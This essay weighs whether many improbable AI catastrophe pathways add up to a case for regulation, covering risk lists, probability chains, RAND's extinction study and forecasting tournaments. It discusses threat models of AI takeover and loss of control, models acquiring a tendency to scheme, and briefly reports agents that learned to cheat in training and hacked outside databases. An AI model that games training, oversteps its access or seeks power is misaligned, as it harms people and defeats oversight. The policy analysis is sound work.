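# Do Many Improbable AI Catastrophes Add Up to a Case for Regulation?

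## The argument and the decision it is meant to settle

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a large disaster in several ways. Terrorists might use a chatbot to help make a pathogen, criminals might use AI tools to shut down hospitals and power stations, or an AI system might pursue a goal that its makers never intended. Many people who follow the subject think each of these is unlikely, but some of them still favour regulating AI. They make the aggregation argument that even if each catastrophe on a long list is improbable, the chance that at least one will happen is high enough to justify regulation.

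A reader who holds roughly this view described it in a comment on *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, an essay by Brian Chau in From the New World. Chau attacks what he calls the "low percent x-risk" (existential risk) community, people who distrust each particular story of AI destroying humanity but still have a general worry about it. The commenter accepted the label and gave three scenarios: training might leave a powerful AI agent with a goal incompatible with human life, somebody might deliberately build a destructive system, or a model might pick up a tendency to scheme from its training data, which a later prompt would set off. The commenter was unwilling to give any of these a probability of zero, and got a low total after adding them up.

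The commenter then asked whether there were good arguments behind those small numbers, or only a reluctance ever to write down a zero. That is a fair worry, and it applies to the whole argument. A low total is also not enough to justify a law, and the comment did not claim it was. Justifying one would take several more assumptions.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

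1. **There are many distinct pathways from AI to catastrophe.** A pathway is one causal route, such as an AI-assisted pathogen. To test this premise, one lists the pathways and strikes out those that describe the same danger twice.
2. **Each pathway has a small but real probability.** The test is to estimate each one and ask what evidence stands behind the estimate.
3. **The combined probability is substantial.** This is the probability that at least one of the listed catastrophes happens in a stated period. Testing it means adding the separate probabilities, with an allowance for causes that several pathways share, and then deciding whether some are too small to count.
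4. **A given rule lowers that probability at acceptable cost.** Here one needs a method for weighing rare catastrophes, a count of what the rule costs (including any new dangers it brings), a comparison with liability, insurance and emergency preparedness, and a close look at the wording of the law.
5. **Liberty does not forbid the rule.** The test is to ask when the state may restrict people for creating a risk, before they have harmed anyone.

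If all five hold, the rule is justified. The conclusion applies to one rule at a time, so a person can accept that the combined probability is substantial and still reject every bill before the legislature.

Suppose the combined probability of an AI catastrophe over some period is 2 per cent, of which the pathogen pathway contributes 0.3 percentage points. A proposed rule on the sale of synthetic DNA affects only that pathway and halves its contribution, so it lowers the combined probability by 0.15 percentage points. The rule's supporters must weigh its costs against that reduction, not against the full 2 per cent.

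Even this assumes that somebody can say what the risk would be without the rule. A reader's comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) explains why this is hard. One can estimate the danger from an asteroid as if nobody did anything about it, but AI exists only because people build it, and companies normally work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. A headline probability of disaster doesn't show how much of that work the forecaster has assumed.

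People who agree about rare disasters can also want quite different laws. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate recorded in 2025, shows this. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants an AI agency modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers would have to show independent experts that a powerful system's harms are acceptably small before releasing it. Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, granted that catastrophes are a classic case for public policy beyond lawsuits after the fact, because the damage could exceed the assets of even the largest company. He still opposed the agency because he expected industries threatened by AI to use it to block useful change. He preferred controls at physical chokepoints, such as requiring firms to screen synthetic DNA orders for signs of a pathogen. He and Tegmark disagree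 largely about the fourth premise, so an argument that stops at the third cannot settle their dispute.

### Catastrophic, existential and tail risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass deaths or comparable damage, whether or not humanity survives it. Existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A tail risk is a harm of low probability and very high severity, named after the thin far end of a probability distribution. Because a tail risk must be improbable, somebody who thinks AI will probably kill everyone does not regard extinction as one.

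Writers on AI define these terms differently. Ball's essay *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses "catastrophic risks" only for extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system, and leaves out cases where the AI itself turns on humanity. The definition above includes both. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, keeps the word "existential" for threats to humanity's continued existence, and complains that critics of technology stretch it to cover the effects of social media. His complaint is fair, because anyone adding up dangers needs to know which ones qualify, and loose terms can lead them to count minor harms.

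The aggregation argument requires only a risk of catastrophe, not of extinction. A pathogen that killed fifty million people would leave the species intact, and few would deny that governments should try to prevent it. Ball himself rejects most talk of extinction but still supports regulation. Replying to a reader of Hyperdimensional, he gave several reasons for doubting existential risk: researchers have made real progress on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), knowledge will stay scattered across firms that guard it, and extra intelligence brings large but not unlimited practical power. He made an exception for biology, where he finds it plausible that an AI system could design a weapon able to wipe out humanity, but his support for rules on catastrophic risk does not depend on that exception.

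Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticise estimates of these probabilities, also accept that even for catastrophes short of extinction, a 1 per cent risk would have drastic implications, including far higher public spending and perhaps a halt to AI development. But they deny that anybody has a sound basis for the 1 per cent figure.

Leaving extinction out weakens the argument in one respect. Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent every life that might otherwise follow, and on that view even a tiny probability of it demands action. A catastrophe that humanity survives would do enormous but finite harm. The case for preventing it therefore depends heavily on how probable it is, and the size of the stakes can't make up for a weak estimate of that probability.

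### The claim that one disaster is likely

The best-known case for drastic action on AI rests on one catastrophe, not the combined risk of many. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that superintelligent AI, AI far more capable than people, could destroy all humans within our lifetimes. In a podcast episode, Bateman and Soares (2025) discuss this claim and his proposal that the United States, China and other countries join forces to stop the technology. If Soares is right, other pathways to catastrophe hardly change the total risk, so there is no need to list them.

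An argument of this kind is a chain of claims. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out a version that starts from the claim that superhuman AI systems, if anyone builds them, will probably be goal-directed, and builds the later steps on it. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, describes calculating the probability of extinction by multiplying the estimated chances that researchers develop AI of superhuman general ability, that it fails to share human goals, and that humanity then dies out, as other species did when they met a more capable rival. A critic who shows that any one step is very improbable therefore makes the whole estimate very low.

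The aggregation argument instead adds up the risks from separate pathways, so refuting one removes only that pathway's share of the total. This makes the argument more robust but also harder to test, since a defender who loses one pathway can rely on the others or add a new one. A single pathway can still be a chain of conditions. A catastrophe caused by an AI-assisted pathogen requires a willing attacker, a model that gives useful help, a laboratory and a failure of public health, and anyone who includes it must multiply the probabilities along that chain before adding the result to the total.

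Much of the public debate treats the two arguments as one. Tokson's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, relies on a survey in which, by his account, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. If the chance is that high, there is no need to add up small risks. Someone who thinks the experts are wrong can reject his case but still has to answer the aggregation argument.

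### Who holds what

The participants do not divide neatly into libertarians who oppose regulation and others who want it.

Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes himself as a conservative and as a libertarian "in most ways that matter for policy". He opposes almost all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation. He makes one exception, for managing catastrophic risk, and in Hyperdimensional he recommends private institutions that would stand between the state and the leading AI developers to do this. He thinks that AI systems that might help attackers cripple hospitals, banks and power plants already exist, and that biological weapons will probably become a real problem soon, so his case does not depend on adding up remote possibilities.

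Chau rejects the "low percent" view at the second premise. In a podcast interview, Khan (2025) introduces him as executive director of the Alliance for the Future, a think tank that expects AI to change the world for the better. In From the New World, Chau objects to the habit of assigning at least a 1 per cent probability to any disaster that cannot be ruled out. He argues that probabilities in large systems are often close to zero or one, just as the chance that every coin in a row lands heads approaches zero as the row gets longer. Chau hints that campaigns about AI risk are authoritarian, but his objection is mathematical and historical and does not depend on opposing state power.

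Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, attack the risk estimates and also appeal to freedom. They take it as a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Political philosophers call this idea public justification. Their position isn't libertarian, because the principle allows a good deal of coercion if the government can explain its grounds to the people it burdens. They want governments to adopt policies that do good on balance even if the risk from AI turns out to be negligible, and restrictions on AI development fail their test.

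One opponent is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* counts among libertarian writers. Thierer defends permissionless innovation, a general freedom to develop new technology without asking an authority first. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he says that the idea "is just about freedom". Yet he allows that precautionary rules may be necessary for particular uses of AI, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition, and for autonomous weapons, whose dangers he calls tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. This concession covers specific dangers, and a total made up of many vaguer ones would not obviously qualify. He also asks whether attempts to control AI worldwide might create larger existential risks than they remove, which challenges the fourth premise.

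On the other side, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, favours precaution. He argues that when nobody can calculate the odds of a catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome. He welcomed SB 1047, a proposed California law that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Arbel and Lin, goes further. It calls for regulating AI as a technology, rather than use by use, with duties that apply before any harm occurs (ex ante oversight).

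Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) is an early and fairly full legal statement of the concern about rare AI disasters. It borrows the term "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who used it for extreme events that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt argues that the market will not deal with such events in AI, because developers race to outdo one another and do not pay for harms that spread across society. He also found that the American and European proposals of the time did not fully cover general-purpose systems, misuse as the technology spreads, or damage to social and political institutions.

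His remedy is a set of five principles:

- Regulators should try to anticipate large-scale harm.
- They should spread their efforts over diverse measures that are unlikely to fail together.
- The measures should keep working as AI systems grow more numerous and more capable.
- Regulators should test new approaches and drop those that fail.
- Cost-benefit analysis should give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

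Kolt supports precaution with more reservations than Tokson does. He criticises the strict precautionary principle, which he describes as putting safety first at all costs, because it neglects what society loses by going without a technology and because regulation can backfire.

Kolt does not add up probabilities either, and his central concept, the black swan, makes them harder to add. A black swan is an event that people fail to see coming, so forecasters have little basis for estimating its probability. By contrast, an asteroid strike is a tail risk whose odds astronomers can estimate from thousands of smaller impacts. The uncertainty about black swans may be a good reason to prepare on several fronts at once, but it doesn't provide a figure for the second premise. Kolt's examples also vary widely. He mentions large-scale crop failures from automated farming and chemical weapons designed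 with drug-discovery software, both of which could kill a great many people. He also mentions text generators deepening political polarisation, which would be a serious harm but not a catastrophe under the definition above.

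## Listing the ways AI could cause a catastrophe

Plenty of published lists seem to confirm the first premise, that there are many distinct pathways from AI to catastrophe. Most were written to alert readers to dangers, and overlapping entries do no harm for that purpose. Adding up probabilities requires a stricter list, because overlaps make the total too high and gaps make it too low.

### What to settle before listing anything

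The list needs a threshold of harm, and writers set different ones. Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples of catastrophe. COVID-19, with an official death toll of about seven million, meets Chin's threshold but not Sotala's, so a probability estimated for one list can't be used in the other. A threshold based only on deaths also leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship, so it needs to cover comparable damage too.

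A risk estimate also needs a time period, since a 1 per cent chance of disaster within ten years is far more alarming than a 1 per cent chance by 2100. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) considers present-day AI systems and those likely to exist in the near future, which is precise enough for a survey of dangers but too vague for estimating a probability.

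Each catastrophe should fall under exactly one entry, so the list needs a rule for borderline cases. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* covers existential risks that arise from human decisions and leaves out takeover by a misaligned AI system. Under that rule, an engineered plague counts as misuse if a terrorist group ordered it, but not if an AI system released it against everyone's wishes.

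The last entry should be for dangers that nobody has named. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples of malicious use are only the ones they can foresee, and Sotala's table of dangerous capabilities includes a line for "something else". Leaving this entry out amounts to giving every unnamed danger a probability of zero. But nobody can check the steps by which an undescribed danger would unfold, so this entry's estimate will be the least reliable on the list. It seems best to report the total both with and without it.

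### What the published lists contain

Hendrycks and colleagues, who work at the Center for AI Safety, sort the risks into four categories by cause. Malicious use covers people who use AI to cause harm intentionally, such as bioterrorists. The AI race covers the competitive pressure on companies and armies to deploy unsafe AI systems or hand control to them. Organizational risks are accidents, leaks and thefts at the organizations that build and use AI. Rogue AIs are systems that people can no longer control.

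One disaster could fall under all four headings. A company racing its rivals might neglect security, a criminal might steal its model and release it as an uncontrolled agent, and the agent might then seek power. A reader who gave each heading a probability could count that disaster four times. The headings still suit the authors' purpose, which was to find places to intervene. The authors also mention that some of their catastrophes are mutually incompatible, but this is no reason to remove any, because two outcomes that exclude each other can each be possible today.

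Sotala instead complained that most earlier discussion of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, followed one story, in which a system becomes superintelligent, escapes from its makers and takes over the world. He thought this story hid the alternatives and gave critics an easy target, since a scenario with so many specific details is unlikely to come true. He therefore looked for paths to catastrophe of the form "A or B or C". His table has rows for how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it is when it stops cooperating, where its abilities come from, how it gets free and how many such systems there are. In one combination, many rather weak systems attack early because each fears a rival will move first. In another, companies and governments gradually hand over decisions until they depend on AI.

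Choosing one option from each row, leaving out the row on cooperation, gives 324 combinations. The rows describe features of a single event, so these are not 324 separate dangers. Nearly all of them would come under rogue AIs in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Sotala shows convincingly that an AI takeover doesn't depend on one particular scenario, but this makes one entry on the list of catastrophes more credible and adds few new entries.

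Chin's list comes closest to what the aggregation argument requires. It has six entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental risk; and geopolitical risk. For each, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence, and draws a flowchart of an example. For weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant knowledge, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A sceptic can ask what evidence supports each arrow in such a chart.

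But Chin doesn't claim that the list of six is complete or that its categories don't overlap. A cyberattack by one state on another, for example, could go under cyber offence or geopolitical risk. Chin included the first three because AI companies already test their models for them, and the others because they have different characteristics and more people now take them seriously. Chin also describes the categories in this literature as fairly subjective, and chose to map pathways without building a quantitative model.

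### Harms that build up slowly

Listing scenarios suits sudden disasters better than slow ones. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. Decisive risk, the more familiar kind, involves an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. Accumulative risk comes from smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Her examples of these smaller harms include disinformation, surveillance, discrimination, leaks of personal data and job losses.

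The aggregation argument adds up small probabilities of large events, whereas Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about small harms, many of them already happening, that combine into one large event. Her hypothesis therefore belongs on the list only once, as the chance that these harms together end in collapse. Anyone who lists disinformation, unemployment and surveillance separately, each with its own chance of ruining civilisation, has probably counted the same collapse three times.

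In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) breaks a closely related idea into three claims: AI will cause several harms, these harms will make one another much worse, and the result will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. He assumes a world in which no single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. These assumptions exclude the classic AI takeover, so the two pathways hardly overlap.

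There is little evidence for the later claims. One of Bales's examples of the damage from cyberattacks is WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That is far less harm than the end of civilisation, and he relies on interactions between harms to explain how the damage could become that severe. He says he wants only to show that the scenario is plausible enough to explore, which is a reason to list it but doesn't establish how probable it is.

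### Chains and alternatives

If we estimate the probability of a catastrophe on the list by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it, we must use the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for an attack with an AI-assisted pathogen in the next ten years:

- There is a 20 per cent chance that a capable group tries.
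- If it tries, there is a 30 per cent chance that an AI model gives it decisive help.
- If it gets that help, there is a 10 per cent chance that it makes and releases the pathogen.
- If it releases the pathogen, there is a 5 per cent chance that the outbreak kills ten million people.

The product is 0.03 per cent. The last probability is conditional on a group having already released a working pathogen, and such a group is probably unusually skilled. An estimator who pictured an average group instead, and wrote 1 per cent rather than 5, would get a fifth of the risk.

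The way a chain is divided into steps can also distort the risk estimate. An author can split a step with a 70 per cent chance into two steps of about 84 per cent each without changing the product. Giving both new steps a 70 per cent chance instead would lower the estimate by 30 per cent without any new evidence.

The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), which multiplies the probabilities of six premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives the first as the claim that people will be able to build, at a bearable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. Later premises are that some misaligned systems will seek power, that they will permanently disempower humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe.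 A shorter version with three premises gives a probability of about 5 per cent. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for the six premises, the result ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, so the chain is much more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the probability. It also covers only one entry on the list of possible catastrophes, and leaves out disasters in which AI gives power to the wrong people.

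*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith with Soares, who advocates an international halt. In Carlsmith's model, catastrophe requires every condition to hold, while Soares thinks any one of several is enough. He argues that humanity will survive only if researchers learn to align AI in time, the leading company can tell a real solution from a fake one, and governments don't wreck the effort. He accepts that these successes tend to go together, because a society competent enough for one is more likely to manage the others, but he still puts the chance of ruin above 90 per cent.

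Carlsmith and Soares disagree largely about what happens by default. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, while Soares asks what has to go right to avoid one. The two methods would give the same answer if the probabilities were accurate. Soares's many causes shouldn't be listed as separate entries, because they are all ways of failing to control a misaligned AI. He sets human misuse aside.

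A realistic model needs both structures. The Forum entry gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together, or if a third condition holds. The pathogen chain also combines the two structures. The attackers need both a helpful model and a laboratory, but they could get the model by tricking a commercial chatbot, stealing one or downloading one that its developer has released freely. A rule that closes one of those routes may lower the risk much less than its supporters expect, because the other two remain open. A rule on something that every attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA, applies whichever route they take.

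### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examines the final step of three such chains. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or changing the climate, not whether it would try.

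Vermeer expects that some people would survive and could rebuild the population even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world. People are too numerous and too widely scattered for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would send less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

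The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with a death rate close to 100 per cent. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them and kill the people there. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as writing that they could not determine whether extinction was likely by this route and could not rule it out.

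Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers call this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, but they add that it is unclear what AI would contribute to it.

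To cause extinction by any of these routes, an AI system would have to have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade or deceive people for long enough, and keep running after its human maintainers were dead. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. These requirements form another chain, and Vermeer does not estimate its probability. The study is evidence about which routes could physically end in extinction.

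The Breakthrough Journal, whose writers have long defended new technology against predictions of doom and distrust most talk of AI apocalypse, objects that extinction is the wrong test. RAND set nuclear war aside because there are too few warheads to kill everyone, although the war might still kill hundreds of millions or even billions. The journal's writers also find RAND's results inconsistent, since an AI system able to take over chemical plants in secret could presumably have more warheads made. The aggregation argument needs only a catastrophe, not extinction, so a nuclear war that AI helps to start belongs back on the list. But the writers otherwise offer the argument little support, because they regard many of the proposed catastrophes as speculative.

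The Existential Risk Observatory criticizes the study from the opposite side in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods, which is really an objection to the missing entry for unnamed dangers. It also argues that an AI system could take control without killing many people, and do what it liked with the rest later. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered with 1,150 dead in the city. The example is weaker than the Observatory suggests, because a German army had also invaded the country. Still, the distinction between taking control and killing everyone is sound, and RAND's test leaves it out.

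Copying RAND's three routes into a list creates another problem, because the routes are weapons and one attacker could use them all. The researchers note that a pathogen would not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. That attack would appear twice in a list with a separate entry for each weapon.

### One danger under several names, or in several pieces

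Double counting is easy to miss when two names for the same catastrophe come from different lists. On 9 September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed biological weapons and a crippling cyberattack as things a rogue AI might cause. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published by Axios the same day, listed biological weapons and cyberattacks under humans with superpowers, separately from machines that resist control. A reader who combined the two lists could easily count the same plague twice. A real event, the Hugging Face incident, could also be filed under either rogue AI or organisational failure, because the OpenAI agents that hacked outside databases had learned to cheat in training but were also working in a poorly secured test environment.

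The same thing can happen when AI is only one item on a wider list. In a 2024 report for the US Department of Homeland Security, RAND assessed AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. A pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus would fit under both AI and pandemics, so anyone adding up all global risks must count it under only one.

Two entries on the list probably overlap if one news report could describe both coming true, if they have the same attacker and victims, or if a single safeguard would prevent both.

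The other error is to lengthen a list by splitting its entries. Bales points out that anyone could divide the harm from disinformation into the harm from what people spread on Monday, the harm from what they spread on Tuesday, and so on. Real examples are more tempting to split. The six ways in RAND's analysis *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* could easily become six entries. That is legitimate as long as the total probability stays the same. If the chance of such a war is 0.6 per cent, the six shares must add up to 0.6 per cent, or 0.1 per cent each on average. Someone who estimates each way separately at 0.5 per cent gets a total of 3 per cent, and people do tend to give the parts a higher total probability than they gave the whole.

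The clearest sign of this error is that the total rises when somebody rewrites the list without new evidence. Another sign is several entries that end in the same event and differ only in a detail such as the date or the tool. The length of a list is not evidence for the aggregation argument, because five entries can describe the same risk as fifty.

The table shows one way to avoid both errors, using a threshold of ten million deaths or comparable damage and a period that ends in 2050. It sorts disasters first by who, if anyone, intended the harm.

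| Entry | What belongs here | What goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People attack with a biological or chemical weapon that AI helped them make | A terrorist group gets help from a chatbot | An AI system releases a pathogen against its operators' wishes |
| People attack by other means with AI's help | A state or a gang shuts down power grids and hospitals | A cyberattack that an AI system starts by itself |
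| An AI system acts against its operators | Any takeover or attack of this kind, whatever the weapon | An AI agent that does the damage its user asked for |
| An accident or a war that nobody planned | A faulty warning system sets off a nuclear exchange | A war that an AI system provokes on purpose |
| Slow erosion ends in collapse | Many smaller harms, with a trigger too small to be a catastrophe by itself | A collapse after an attack that already passed the threshold |
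| Anything else | Dangers that nobody has described | Variants of the entries above |

How finely to divide the entries depends on the rule under debate. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) explains that a measure against one danger can make another worse. Restricting the most powerful models to governments and trusted companies might keep them from terrorists, but it would also concentrate power in a few hands. A single entry for deliberate misuse would hide that conflict, so a legislator considering such a restriction should list terrorism and the abuse of concentrated power separately.

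## Estimating the probability of each catastrophe

Each catastrophe on the list needs a probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to defend such an estimate to a sceptic. A forecaster can count similar past events, deduce the probability from a model of how the world works, or ask people to trust a judgment. They argue that none of these gives governments a usable probability of human extinction from AI. They concentrate on extinction, but the aggregation argument also includes lesser catastrophes, so their objections may be weaker for some entries on the list than for others.

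### Past frequencies

Car insurers estimate risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor give a rough figure of 20 per cent for how much the estimate might change if an insurer chose a different dataset, which insurers can tolerate. They find no usable reference class for extinction through AI. Others have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

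Even a long record of past events may not help much in estimating the probability of a catastrophe, as the blogger titotal shows with terrorism in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a power law, a curve on which attacks become steadily rarer as they become deadlier. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives terrorists a 3 in a billion chance of wiping out humanity in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this estimate seriously. The pattern holds over three orders of magnitude, the extension covers another seven, and a slight downward bend in the curve would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller. The slope of the curve also changed considerably during the 50 years studied.

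An attack that killed ten million people would be closer in scale to past attacks than extinction would, but it would still be thousands of times deadlier than any on record. Most recorded attacks also happened before AI could help anyone carry them out. They can therefore serve as a baseline at most, and anyone estimating the probability must then judge how much AI adds to it.

### Causal models

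Narayanan and Kapoor accept a calculated probability of extinction only for asteroids. Astronomers have a record of smaller impacts, and they can use data from nuclear weapons tests to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. No comparable evidence exists for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it matches the brain, but they also have to guess how much computing the brain does, and their models don't cover loss of control.

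A chain of conditional steps, like the one for an AI-assisted pathogen, is also a causal model, but its inputs are guesses. As a warning, titotal cites Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver assumed that Trump had to survive six stages and had a 50 per cent chance at each. Trump won, and Silver had probably overlooked that success at one stage made success at the next more likely.

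Multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If each of the four guesses in the pathogen chain could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 81 times too high or too low. Some errors will usually cancel out, but careful people's estimates can still easily differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

### Judgment, and the 2022 tournament

Without a good record or model, a forecaster can offer only a personal judgment. The most thorough attempt to collect such judgments is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Roughly half of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mainly about politics and economics.

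According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, participants made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams over four stages. The organisers gave prizes for well-argued explanations. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 any time soon, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and earned more the closer they came.

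The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, described in *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a round from May and June 2026, in which forecasters gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then.

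| What AI causes | Whose median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| The same | AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| The same, if AI progress is slow | Experts, 2026 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | Experts, 2026 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people remain | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
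| The same | AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These figures can't be used directly as probabilities for the listed catastrophes. They are for events that kill a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, while the list counts anything above ten million deaths, so a consistent forecaster should give the list a higher probability. The figures also cover all AI catastrophes together, so entering 12 per cent under "an AI system acts against its operators" and then adding a separate figure for AI-assisted plagues would count the plagues twice. The closest figure for a single pathway is the superforecasters' 0.8 per cent for a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100, which includes pathogens made without AI.

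In the 2026 survey, the median expert also gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that AI will cause a major harm event by 2050. These much larger numbers are easy to misuse because an event qualifies if it kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, so a bad train crash caused by AI could count.

#### Why the forecasters disagree

The medians show little of the disagreement. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, in 2022 a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to distinguish from zero on the published graph.

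Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion, although the organisers paid people for persuasive arguments. They suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, since they could not be proved wrong for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent.

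The choice of participants probably affected the medians too. According to the full report, as quoted in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about AI. Another commenter points out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may therefore be unusual.

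The wording of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, it gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thinks that experts and superforecasters are less easily swayed, which is plausible, but the tournament did not test this. Even an effect one hundredth as large would exceed the gap between experts and superforecasters.

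#### What the early results show

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems achieved it in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

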